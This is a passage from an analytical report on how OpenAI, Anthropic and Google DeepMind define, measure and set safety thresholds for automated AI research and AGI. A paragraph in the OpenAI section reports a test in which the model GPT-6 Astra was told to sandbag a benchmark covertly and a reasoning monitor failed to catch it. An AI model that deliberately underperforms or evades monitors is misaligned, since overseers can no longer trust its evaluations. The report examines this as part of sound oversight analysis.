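Companies would also have to divide research into the same tasks. Investigating a failed training run might earn AL4 as a single task, but if it were split up, reading the logs might earn AL5 and deciding whether to restart the run might earn AL3. Epoch AI tried to split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, but acknowledges that others could choose a different level of detail. Anthropic's 378 finest categories are already far more detailed than Epoch AI's list.

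Differences in method make the companies' existing figures hard to compare. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted them by how long they would take a person. Each company also used its own AI judge, so the difference doesn't show that Claude was better.

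The index is more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies, provided that the company keeps the same tasks, weights and judge. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow AI development. The outside evaluators that Amodei promised to admit would also monitor these metrics. They could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often their ratings matched Claude's. If the same evaluators did this at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with the same task list and weights, they could compare the companies. If a rival announced a figure of 40% without such a check, readers couldn't tell whether it had automated more of its research than Anthropic or used a judge that gives higher ratings.

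## Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI and of autonomous research

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have set a dated research goal like OpenAI's. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of the laboratory in August 2026, told the Financial Times in November that AI models increasingly help build their successors and that Google would keep human oversight of this work. Neither *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) nor *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) reports a date by which AI would do the research alone. The company's safety policy sets thresholds for AI that does machine-learning research, which trigger safeguards, but it doesn't predict when AI will reach them.

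Two of Google DeepMind's founders have forecast AGI, and its researchers have published scales for rating how capable and how independent an AI system is.

### Hassabis's definition of AGI

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, defined AGI at Davos in January 2026 as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed the word "all". In his explanation, quoted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he said AGI would have to match the scientists and artists whom people most admire. It would need to propose a breakthrough conjecture, which Hassabis considers much harder than proving one, and to create a new genre of art instead of imitating old ones. It would also need physical intelligence, such as an elite athlete's control of the body.

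He also expects AGI to be consistent. In Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026), he complains that models can win gold medals at mathematics Olympiads and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. He says human experts don't make mistakes on trivial problems in their own field.

The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying in February that his definition "has never changed". But the quotation mentions only cognitive abilities, as does the account of his definition in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), from October. If he still requires physical intelligence, AGI by his definition also depends on robotics, which he described in January as "way off", and could arrive years later than if he requires only cognitive abilities.

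### Tests of consistency and invention

In July 2025 Hassabis described a test for AGI. According to Infobae's *El director de Google DeepMind señala solo un 50% de probabilidad* (2025), he would give a system tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do, then have a few hundred of the world's best experts spend a month or two looking for flaws. If they found none, he would be fairly sure that the system was general. The proposal is unusually concrete, and outsiders could carry it out if the developer gave them access. It is also very strict, since that many experts would probably find some flaw in almost any system in that time.

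Hassabis's later "Einstein test" measures whether a system can invent. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this "would be AGI".

The system in this test would start with some of the groundwork done. By 1911, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he later used. The system would still have to do the work that took Einstein four more years.

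The test would be hard to run cleanly. A single misdated later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer, and the people writing the prompts would know what answer the system should reach. Far less text survives from before 1912 than developers now use to train a model, so a system might fail simply because it had too little training data.

Passing the test wouldn't be enough to meet Hassabis's own definition of AGI. A system could rediscover general relativity and still play chess like an amateur, which is one of the flaws he points out in current models. Failing would show little about whether a system is AGI, because almost no human physicist would pass.

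Hassabis's distinction between asking and answering questions has become more important since he drew it. In January he said that today's systems were nowhere near real invention, however many Erdős problems they solved. (Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions.) In November, according to the business news site Inc. Russia, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with Claude. The proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. It passed the main independent technical checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, hadn't yet recognised it as solved. Even this proof would count as answering a question by Hassabis's January standard, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859.

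### Hassabis's dates and Legg's probability

Hassabis moved his forecast dates much earlier during 2026. He gave his latest forecast to The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October, and Tom's Guide covers it in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Date of statement | Forecast | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% chance within five years | By 2030 | Infobae |
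| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | About 2031–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 | Business Standard |
| Around the end of May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |

From January to October, the midpoint of his range moved from about 2033 to early 2029. The exact path is less certain because the October profile gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, while The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite longer ones. Only the July 2025 statement includes a probability, so it is the only one anybody could score properly. It also fits poorly with the ranges he gave that winter, which began after the date by which he had given a 50% chance.

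Hassabis attributes some of his confidence to progress with agents. But in January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as learning continually after training, memory and long-term planning. In April he still listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems. A forecast that depends on a future breakthrough should have a wide range, and "two to three years" is narrow. Tom's Guide also reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat the shorter dates with some caution.

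Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's forecasts, shares Hassabis's January definition and prefers his January dates. He doesn't expect AGI this decade. Marcus is right that the definition and the newer dates are hard to reconcile, but the change alone doesn't show which forecast was wrong. AI also advanced a great deal between January and October.

In November, Shane Legg, another co-founder, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. His definition of AGI, which dates from the early 2000s, is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. If he still uses this definition, his AGI would need to do much less than Hassabis's, because most people can't invent a theory of gravity. The two founders' dates are close together, but they may refer to different levels of capability.

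Their forecasts also aren't company targets. Hassabis gave his latest one after he stopped running the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu calls AGI the laboratory's guiding ambition, but Mint, reporting on his interview, adds that AGI has no universally agreed definition.

### "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind's researchers have treated AGI as a series of levels since 2023. In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine existing definitions and proposed rating AI systems by performance and generality. They wanted ratings to depend on what a system can do, not on how it works or whether anyone has deployed it. They count physical tasks toward generality but don't require them for AGI.

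The performance scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
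| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system has to reach a given level on a clearly defined task, and a general one has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was therefore superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 was "Emerging AGI", although it wrote short essays at a competent level.

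Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI, which no public system had then reached, best matched most existing definitions. Hassabis's definition is far more demanding. Even Exceptional AGI could fall short of it, because the 99th percentile of physicists includes thousands of people who are not Einstein's equals. Google DeepMind could therefore build Competent AGI years before it built AGI by Hassabis's definition.

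Checking such a claim against the levels requires a test, which the paper doesn't provide. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they wanted testers to keep adding new tasks.

### Autonomy as a separate choice

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a different scale, which describes how people and AI divide the work:

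| Level | Division of the work | General AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | None needed, because competent narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | Competent AGI |
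| 4: Expert | AI drives the work, and the person gives guidance or does parts of it | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

More capable AI makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. Morris and colleagues give the example of a driving instructor, who needs a car that the learner has to steer even when fully autonomous cars are available. Similarly, a laboratory could have a system capable of running a research project and use it only to check references. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous".

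Google DeepMind rates performance and autonomy separately, so a date for AGI isn't a date for autonomous research. Even if Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, Google could still require a scientist to approve every experiment. The level names can be misleading because "Expert" is Level 3 for performance and Level 4 for autonomy.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an outside assessment of several AGI definitions, credits the framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays. It objects that no formal procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. In a September 2025 revision, the company renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the same percentile.

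### What has extended the levels

Outside researchers have proposed finer scales. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to classifying systems as only "narrow" or "general" and proposed five grades of generality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It names its levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

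Google DeepMind published its own extension in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) splits general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes that testers give people and AI the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. An independent auditor would check the tasks and results.

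This fills part of the gap that Morris and colleagues left, but it would change the comparison group from adults skilled at the task to a sample representing adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating 99% of that sample at problem solving is much easier than beating 99% of professional scientists. Burnell and colleagues say that even 99th-percentile scores on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from them.

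Creativity isn't one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would test related abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking, but they doubt that anyone can isolate and measure creativity objectively. Creativity is the ability Hassabis most often says AI lacks, so doing well on the whole framework wouldn't show whether a system meets his definition. Several faculties, including learning and metacognition, also still lacked good tests.

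### A mathematician in the loop

The names of Google's research systems suggest partnership. The AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) presents a similar system for mathematics and argues that such tools should be "human-in-the-loop by default".

The user discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves a research question and a set of goals before work begins. The coordinator assigns the goals to other agents, which search the literature, write code and draft proofs. Reviewer agents must approve each report. The coordinator asks the user for help if the work stalls, and the user can redirect the work at any time.

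One early user, Marc Lackenby, asked the system a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory: can every finite group be described by a list of rules such that deleting any one of them would make the group infinite? The system worked on a proof and a disproof at the same time. An agent produced a proof, but a reviewer agent found a flaw in it. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, Lackenby generalised it, and a final AI review caught two small errors.

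"Collaborator" describes this well, because Lackenby chose the problem and supplied a step that the proof needed, but he hadn't thought of the strategy. He concluded that the system works best when the user knows the field. Zheng and colleagues chose this case because it was a success, and they acknowledge that other users found the system less effective.

Google DeepMind also built a mode with no human in the loop to test the system on benchmarks. Epoch AI ran it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), then a record, while the underlying Gemini model had scored 19%. Part of the gain may have come from extra computing, because the system had no limit on how many tokens it could use. The system can evidently work at very different levels of autonomy, so "human-in-the-loop" describes how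 Google wants people to use it, not the limit of what it can do alone.

### Grading mathematics by autonomy and significance

Google DeepMind has a more precise label for finished results. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) introduced Aletheia, an agent that writes a solution, checks it and revises it until it passes or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. They graded each result twice because they worried that the public couldn't tell a major advance from a trivial one, and that companies and mathematicians both gain attention by exaggerating AI's part.

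The letter records who supplied the core mathematics. H means that people did, with inessential help from AI. C means that people and AI both made essential contributions. A means that AI produced the core content "without any essential human intervention".

The number shows significance on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means negligible novelty, 1 means minor novelty, 2 means publishable in a good journal, 3 means a major advance fit for one of the top five journals, and 4 means a once-in-a-generation breakthrough.

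| Result | Grade | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry | A2 | All the mathematical content |
| Bounds on systems of interacting particles | C2 | The strategy, which people turned into a proof |
| Generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | C2 | The first solution and a proposed generalisation |
| Speed limits for a type of algorithm | H2 | A better version of one step |
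| Erdős problem 1051 | A1 | The solution |
| Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 | A0 | Full or partial solutions |

No result reached Level 3. Feng and colleagues warned that an A2 rating doesn't mean AI has caught up with human mathematicians, because Level 2 covers nearly everything professionals publish.

The two grades separate a result's significance from how independently the AI produced it. If mathematicians accept the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would surely be a 4 for significance, but its letter grade for autonomy would depend on how much Alpöge contributed. An elementary result can therefore be stronger evidence of independence than an extraordinary one.

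The word "essential" leaves room for judgement. Feng and colleagues gave the Erdős solutions an A even though people had corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them. They would also give an H to a project in which a conversation with AI inspired the key idea, even if the research would never have happened without it. The letter therefore depends on who wrote the mathematics rather than on whose contribution made the research possible.

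### Who chose, steered and checked the eigenweights result

The eigenweights paper makes the strongest claim of autonomy in the set, but its problem came from people. Tony Feng, one of Aletheia's lead developers, had come across these constants in research with two other mathematicians. Together they could calculate some of the constants but had no general formula. They put one family, whose answer they knew, into an internal test for AI models. An early model eventually solved it with a proof they preferred to their own. They then gave Aletheia the general problem.

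People steered Aletheia very little. Feng and colleagues' "human-AI interaction card" shows three requests, one for each of three types of group. Aletheia answered each correctly, using methods from a branch of mathematics that the three researchers didn't know well. People split the problem into types and chose their order, but this was a modest contribution. An earlier Google system, Gemini Deep Think, failed on all three requests with the same underlying model and a similar amount of computing.

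Aletheia checked its own work before returning it. Feng wrote the final paper, because the team believes that only people can take responsibility for one, and submitted it for publication. The card lists all three answers as "fully correct" but names no outside checker. The team released the prompts and raw outputs, so anyone with enough expertise can look for mistakes.

Aletheia did most of the analysis phase in Epoch AI's breakdown of research, while people decided what to study and wrote up the result. People also picked this success from a wider set of trials on research problems, and AI made no progress alone on most of those problems. An A2 rating shows that a system can work independently on a problem that suits it, but it doesn't show how often the system will do so.

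### Erdős solutions that were already in print

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked "open" on a website that tracks them, and mathematicians graded its answers. The trial gives a success rate and shows how easily a claim of autonomous discovery can be overstated.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 |
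| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Fifty of Aletheia's answers were correct only under an interpretation of the question that Erdős didn't intend, often one that made it trivial. Of the other 13, five identified solutions already in print, and four gave correct arguments for which human checkers later found an earlier solution. One of those four problems was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose writers seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students. The remaining four results appeared to be new, but two of them solved only part of a problem.

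People had earlier presented AI-assisted solutions to four Erdős problems as new, then learned that the literature already covered them, although in one case the AI's argument was different. Feng and colleagues therefore claimed no novelty for nine of their 13 results and called their classification of the rest "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They concluded that many of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

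The researchers also searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the four rediscovered solutions. The model may still have absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The letter grades cover only human contributions from people working on the project, so a proof that the model partly reproduced from an old paper in its training data would still look like the AI's own work.

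### Independence on FirstProof

FirstProof, a set of ten problems that academic mathematicians released in February 2026, largely avoided this difficulty because the mathematicians had solved the problems themselves and kept nearly all of the solutions offline. Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia the text unchanged and didn't intervene. They report that most of the experts they consulted judged that Aletheia had solved six of the ten, though two of the seven who assessed one of the solutions disagreed.

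However, the six solutions are the best results from two runs with different underlying models, one of which solved four problems and the other five. On three of the six, one run gave a correct answer and the other gave a wrong or inadequate one, so someone had to know which answer to keep. OpenAI also claimed likely solutions to six of the problems, and experts quickly found a flaw in one. OpenAI said people had given its model some guidance but didn't disclose how much, so nobody could assign those solutions a letter on Google DeepMind's scale.

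## Research automation thresholds in the three companies' safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announce research milestones as achievements, but each also defines automated research in its safety policy as a capability threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or, in some cases, stop development.

The thresholds are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

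| Policy | Threshold | What would cross it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High | The same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Not reached, since Astra was below High |
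| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Automated R&D | AI that could replace all research staff, or a doubling of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI | Not reached by Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Acceleration and automation | AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, or that could replace a research team | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |

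### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's original framework, published in December 2023, included research ability in a broader category called Model Autonomy. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, made AI self-improvement a separate category. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

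OpenAI apparently still used this comparison in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, defines the Critical level for cybersecurity in almost the same words as version 2, which suggests that the framework was still in force.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in self-improvement if it can improve itself recursively, which the company equates with fully automated AI R&D. One sign would be "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other would be an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

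At the High threshold, OpenAI must meet a stricter security standard. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for such a model.

OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to be sure that the speed-up would last, AI would advance in that time as much as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the threshold too permissive, partly because Anthropic requires only a doubling. It also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and hasn't defined a generational improvement or "several months".

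The post proposes that OpenAI should instead halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer, but nobody could apply it reliably yet. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

The Critical level could also conflict with OpenAI's goal for March 2028, because the "fully automated AI researcher" that Jakub Pachocki described in October 2025 sounds very much like fully automated AI R&D. If OpenAI built one before it had specified the safeguards, it would have to stop under its own policy. The company is preparing for something like this. In a job advertisement for the team that runs the framework, OpenAI wrote that accelerated AI development "may culminate in recursive self-improvement".

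### The tests behind the GPT-6 Astra verdict

The first models OpenAI judged under version 2 were below High in all three risk categories, according to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*. By 3 September 2026, when OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra, only self-improvement was still below High. OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical risks and Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI based the self-improvement verdict on five tests:

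- Debugging: find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days.
- Kernels: write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
- Pretraining: train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible on one processor.
- Post-training: improve a small open-source model in five hours, also on one processor.
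- Competitions: solve 72 machine-learning problems, mostly from public contests.

Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI said this was a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its indicative threshold for High. It did not compare the other four results with a threshold. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at pretraining, but OpenAI cautioned that success in such a small setup doesn't show that a model can design and run the much larger training runs used for the company's best systems.

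All five tests measure capability, while the High level is defined by impact. A model could fix 90% of the bugs and hardly speed up research if people spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, or fail to fix half of them and still save every researcher hours a day on routine code. OpenAI doesn't explain in the report why its debugging threshold corresponds to a mid-career assistant, though it may have had an unpublished reason for thinking so.

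Another problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a software-engineering benchmark and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning never caught it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It also describes its capability results in general as a lower bound. A score below the threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a score above it would be.

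Outside organisations tested Astra's biological and cyber capabilities, but OpenAI reported no outside test of self-improvement. METR's June evaluation covered an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and addressed fully automated research, which is far above the High threshold.

### A research intern below the High level

Three days after reporting that Astra was below the High threshold, OpenAI declared that it had a research intern. The two statements are compatible as worded. OpenAI's intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while a mid-career engineer would normally need less direction and handle larger problems. OpenAI also considers the intern goal met if a system can do certain tasks, whereas High requires a large effect on the work of "every" researcher. An intern could do a few impressive jobs for a few teams and still have far less effect than High requires.

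OpenAI's figures on agent use give some support to the idea that the effect was uneven. In mid-August, the research staff member at the 90th percentile used roughly 11 times as much computing through agents as the median member. This gap doesn't prove that lighter users benefited less, since they may have given the agents simpler jobs or used them more efficiently, but it makes it harder to assume that the effect was large for everyone.

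The debugging test supports both of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI's September post about the intern gave no success rate for tasks that take several days. Its report on Astra does include some bugs that took researchers that long, and Astra fixed most of the full set. This makes the intern claim more believable, although OpenAI doesn't say how many of the nine bugs Astra failed to fix were among the longest. Astra's score was also too low to meet the High threshold.

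The two statements would have been harder to reconcile under OpenAI's October 2025 wording, which required interns to "meaningfully accelerate" its researchers. High is defined by a similar effect, so OpenAI would have had to explain how much acceleration is meaningful but still less than a good assistant would provide.

Even without that condition, OpenAI reported in September that its staff had the impression of a meaningful speed-up. According to its framework, the High threshold matters because reaching it suggests that "AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate". The speed-up that staff described is close to what the threshold is meant to detect.

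OpenAI's November survey allows a rough estimate of how close the company might be to the High threshold. The answers implied that agents make research staff about 1.7 times as productive, so the agents are worth about 0.7 of an average colleague to each person. A strong mid-career engineer who worked only as an assistant might be worth about that much. The estimate can't show that Astra had reached High, because it relies on a hypothetical question and staff may have had better agents in November than in early September. But it measures something much closer to High than the speed of a small training run does.

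OpenAI's two answers don't contradict each other, but it based its "no" on the less relevant kind of evidence. It already collects data on what agents do for its researchers. It could use that data to estimate whether the agents help researchers as much as a mid-career engineer would, and publish the estimate with the benchmark scores.

### Anthropic's threshold before and after the rewrite

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company has since added one and changed it four times, as the policy's changelog and the version history published by Anthropic (2026) show:

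| Version | Date | Research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research work, and dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Included AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Specified that AI progress must double, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
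| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Specified that a large effect from AI isn't enough if overall progress is constant or slowing |

The entry-level threshold was the closest equivalent in these policies to OpenAI's research intern. It was stricter because AI had to automate the work fully, while OpenAI's intern only has to carry out some tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

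METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who work with a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but the sample was very small, and everyone in it worked for the company whose obligations depended on the result.

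Two weeks after that determination, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that had no entry-level threshold. It rewrote the whole document and, although the timing looks convenient, gave a broader reason for the change: one developer that paused alone could leave the least careful companies to set the pace. Anthropic also kept a separate category for AI that could sabotage important work, one of the main worries behind the entry-level threshold. It now writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured research thresholds, which would be roughly similar to the one it removed.

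Under version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled, the doubling was plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to more staff or computing power, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

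Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of gains into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would make it 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling what researchers produce, which doesn't necessarily double progress.

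The April clarification made a large difference because, in March, Anthropic's research staff had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. If the threshold in version 3.0 was read as a measure of productivity, the company might have crossed it within weeks. The July revision also excluded a looser reading, in which AI's help could count even if other factors cancelled out its effect on overall progress.

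Anthropic had good arguments for both changes. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and neither busier researchers nor steady progress shows that this has begun. Still, each change removed an interpretation under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner, and the company made both while its models were getting closer to it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

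### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and didn't meet the test of dramatic acceleration. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, it again found no sustained twofold speed-up. But the same month, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

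The word "sustained" may reconcile these statements, because a few months of fast progress don't establish a trend. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. However, the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic "expects", so the company doesn't have to wait until a trend is established.

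Whether the threshold had been crossed became much less clear in October, when METR estimated that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3) and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. These estimates led METR's Ajeya Cotra to think Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

The policy can support a different conclusion, because it requires progress to be double both the earlier rate and the rate Anthropic would expect now without much help from AI. If the earlier rate was 1 and the current rate is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors contributed 0.2, so the rate without AI would be 1.2. The current rate is only about 1.7 times that. To be double the rate without AI, the current rate would have to be about 2.7, if AI's share of the increase stayed the same. That is within METR's range but well above its best guess.

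Other parts of the wording favour Cotra's view. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI is substantially responsible, and an estimate of 80% surely satisfies that. If the earlier rate is the only baseline, METR's best guess also meets the test exactly. Anthropic's negative verdicts in July and September were defensible, but after METR's report the company would need to explain which baseline it used and what rate it estimated.

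Under the policy, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion doesn't determine the outcome. If Anthropic decided that it had, it would have to obtain a public outside review whenever it withheld important information from its regular risk report.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind separates acceleration from automation more clearly than the other two companies do. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

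The acceleration level depends on whether AI has already sped up progress. No benchmark could establish that, because a model might pass every test and not be used. Google would have to compare the recent pace of progress with the earlier pace and estimate how much AI had contributed, as METR did at Anthropic. The word "substantially" also leaves more room for judgement than a doubling does.

Google's automation level is lower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires replacing one team rather than an entire research staff. But "any" team could mean whichever team Google picked, including the one with the hardest job, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

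In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either level. That judgment doesn't cover the models the company released in autumn 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, has since said that AI models increasingly help to build their successors, which is what the acceleration level is meant to track. He didn't say how much faster progress had become, so his remark doesn't show that Google has reached that level.

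### Reasons to announce early and cross late

A company that announces a research milestone can expect attention from investors, customers and recruits. If it set a public date, it also avoids having to admit a miss. A company that reports crossing a safety threshold can expect new obligations and harder questions from governments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that safety policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company therefore has reasons to announce a milestone on weaker evidence than it would require before reporting that it had crossed a threshold.

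Rating Astra High in self-improvement would have required little of OpenAI immediately. The specific safeguard that the framework lists for that level is a High standard of security, which Astra already had to meet because of its biological and chemical capabilities. The larger effect would have been strategic, because Astra would then have been one level below Critical, at which a halt is required.

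OpenAI has also accepted far more burdensome verdicts than this one. In August 2026, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra and restricted its own use of the model before confirming the rating. This is hard to explain if the company simply avoids thresholds that would slow it down. But the attack on Hugging Face had just made the cyber risk very visible, and nothing comparable had happened with self-improvement.

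OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to cybersecurity than to self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it acted when it could no longer rule out the higher level. For self-improvement, it reported that Astra "does not reach" High, based on a test in which the model fixed nearly four-fifths of the bugs and on four other tests with no stated threshold. OpenAI's staff were already reporting meaningful acceleration, so if it had asked whether it could rule out High, it might well have found that it couldn't.

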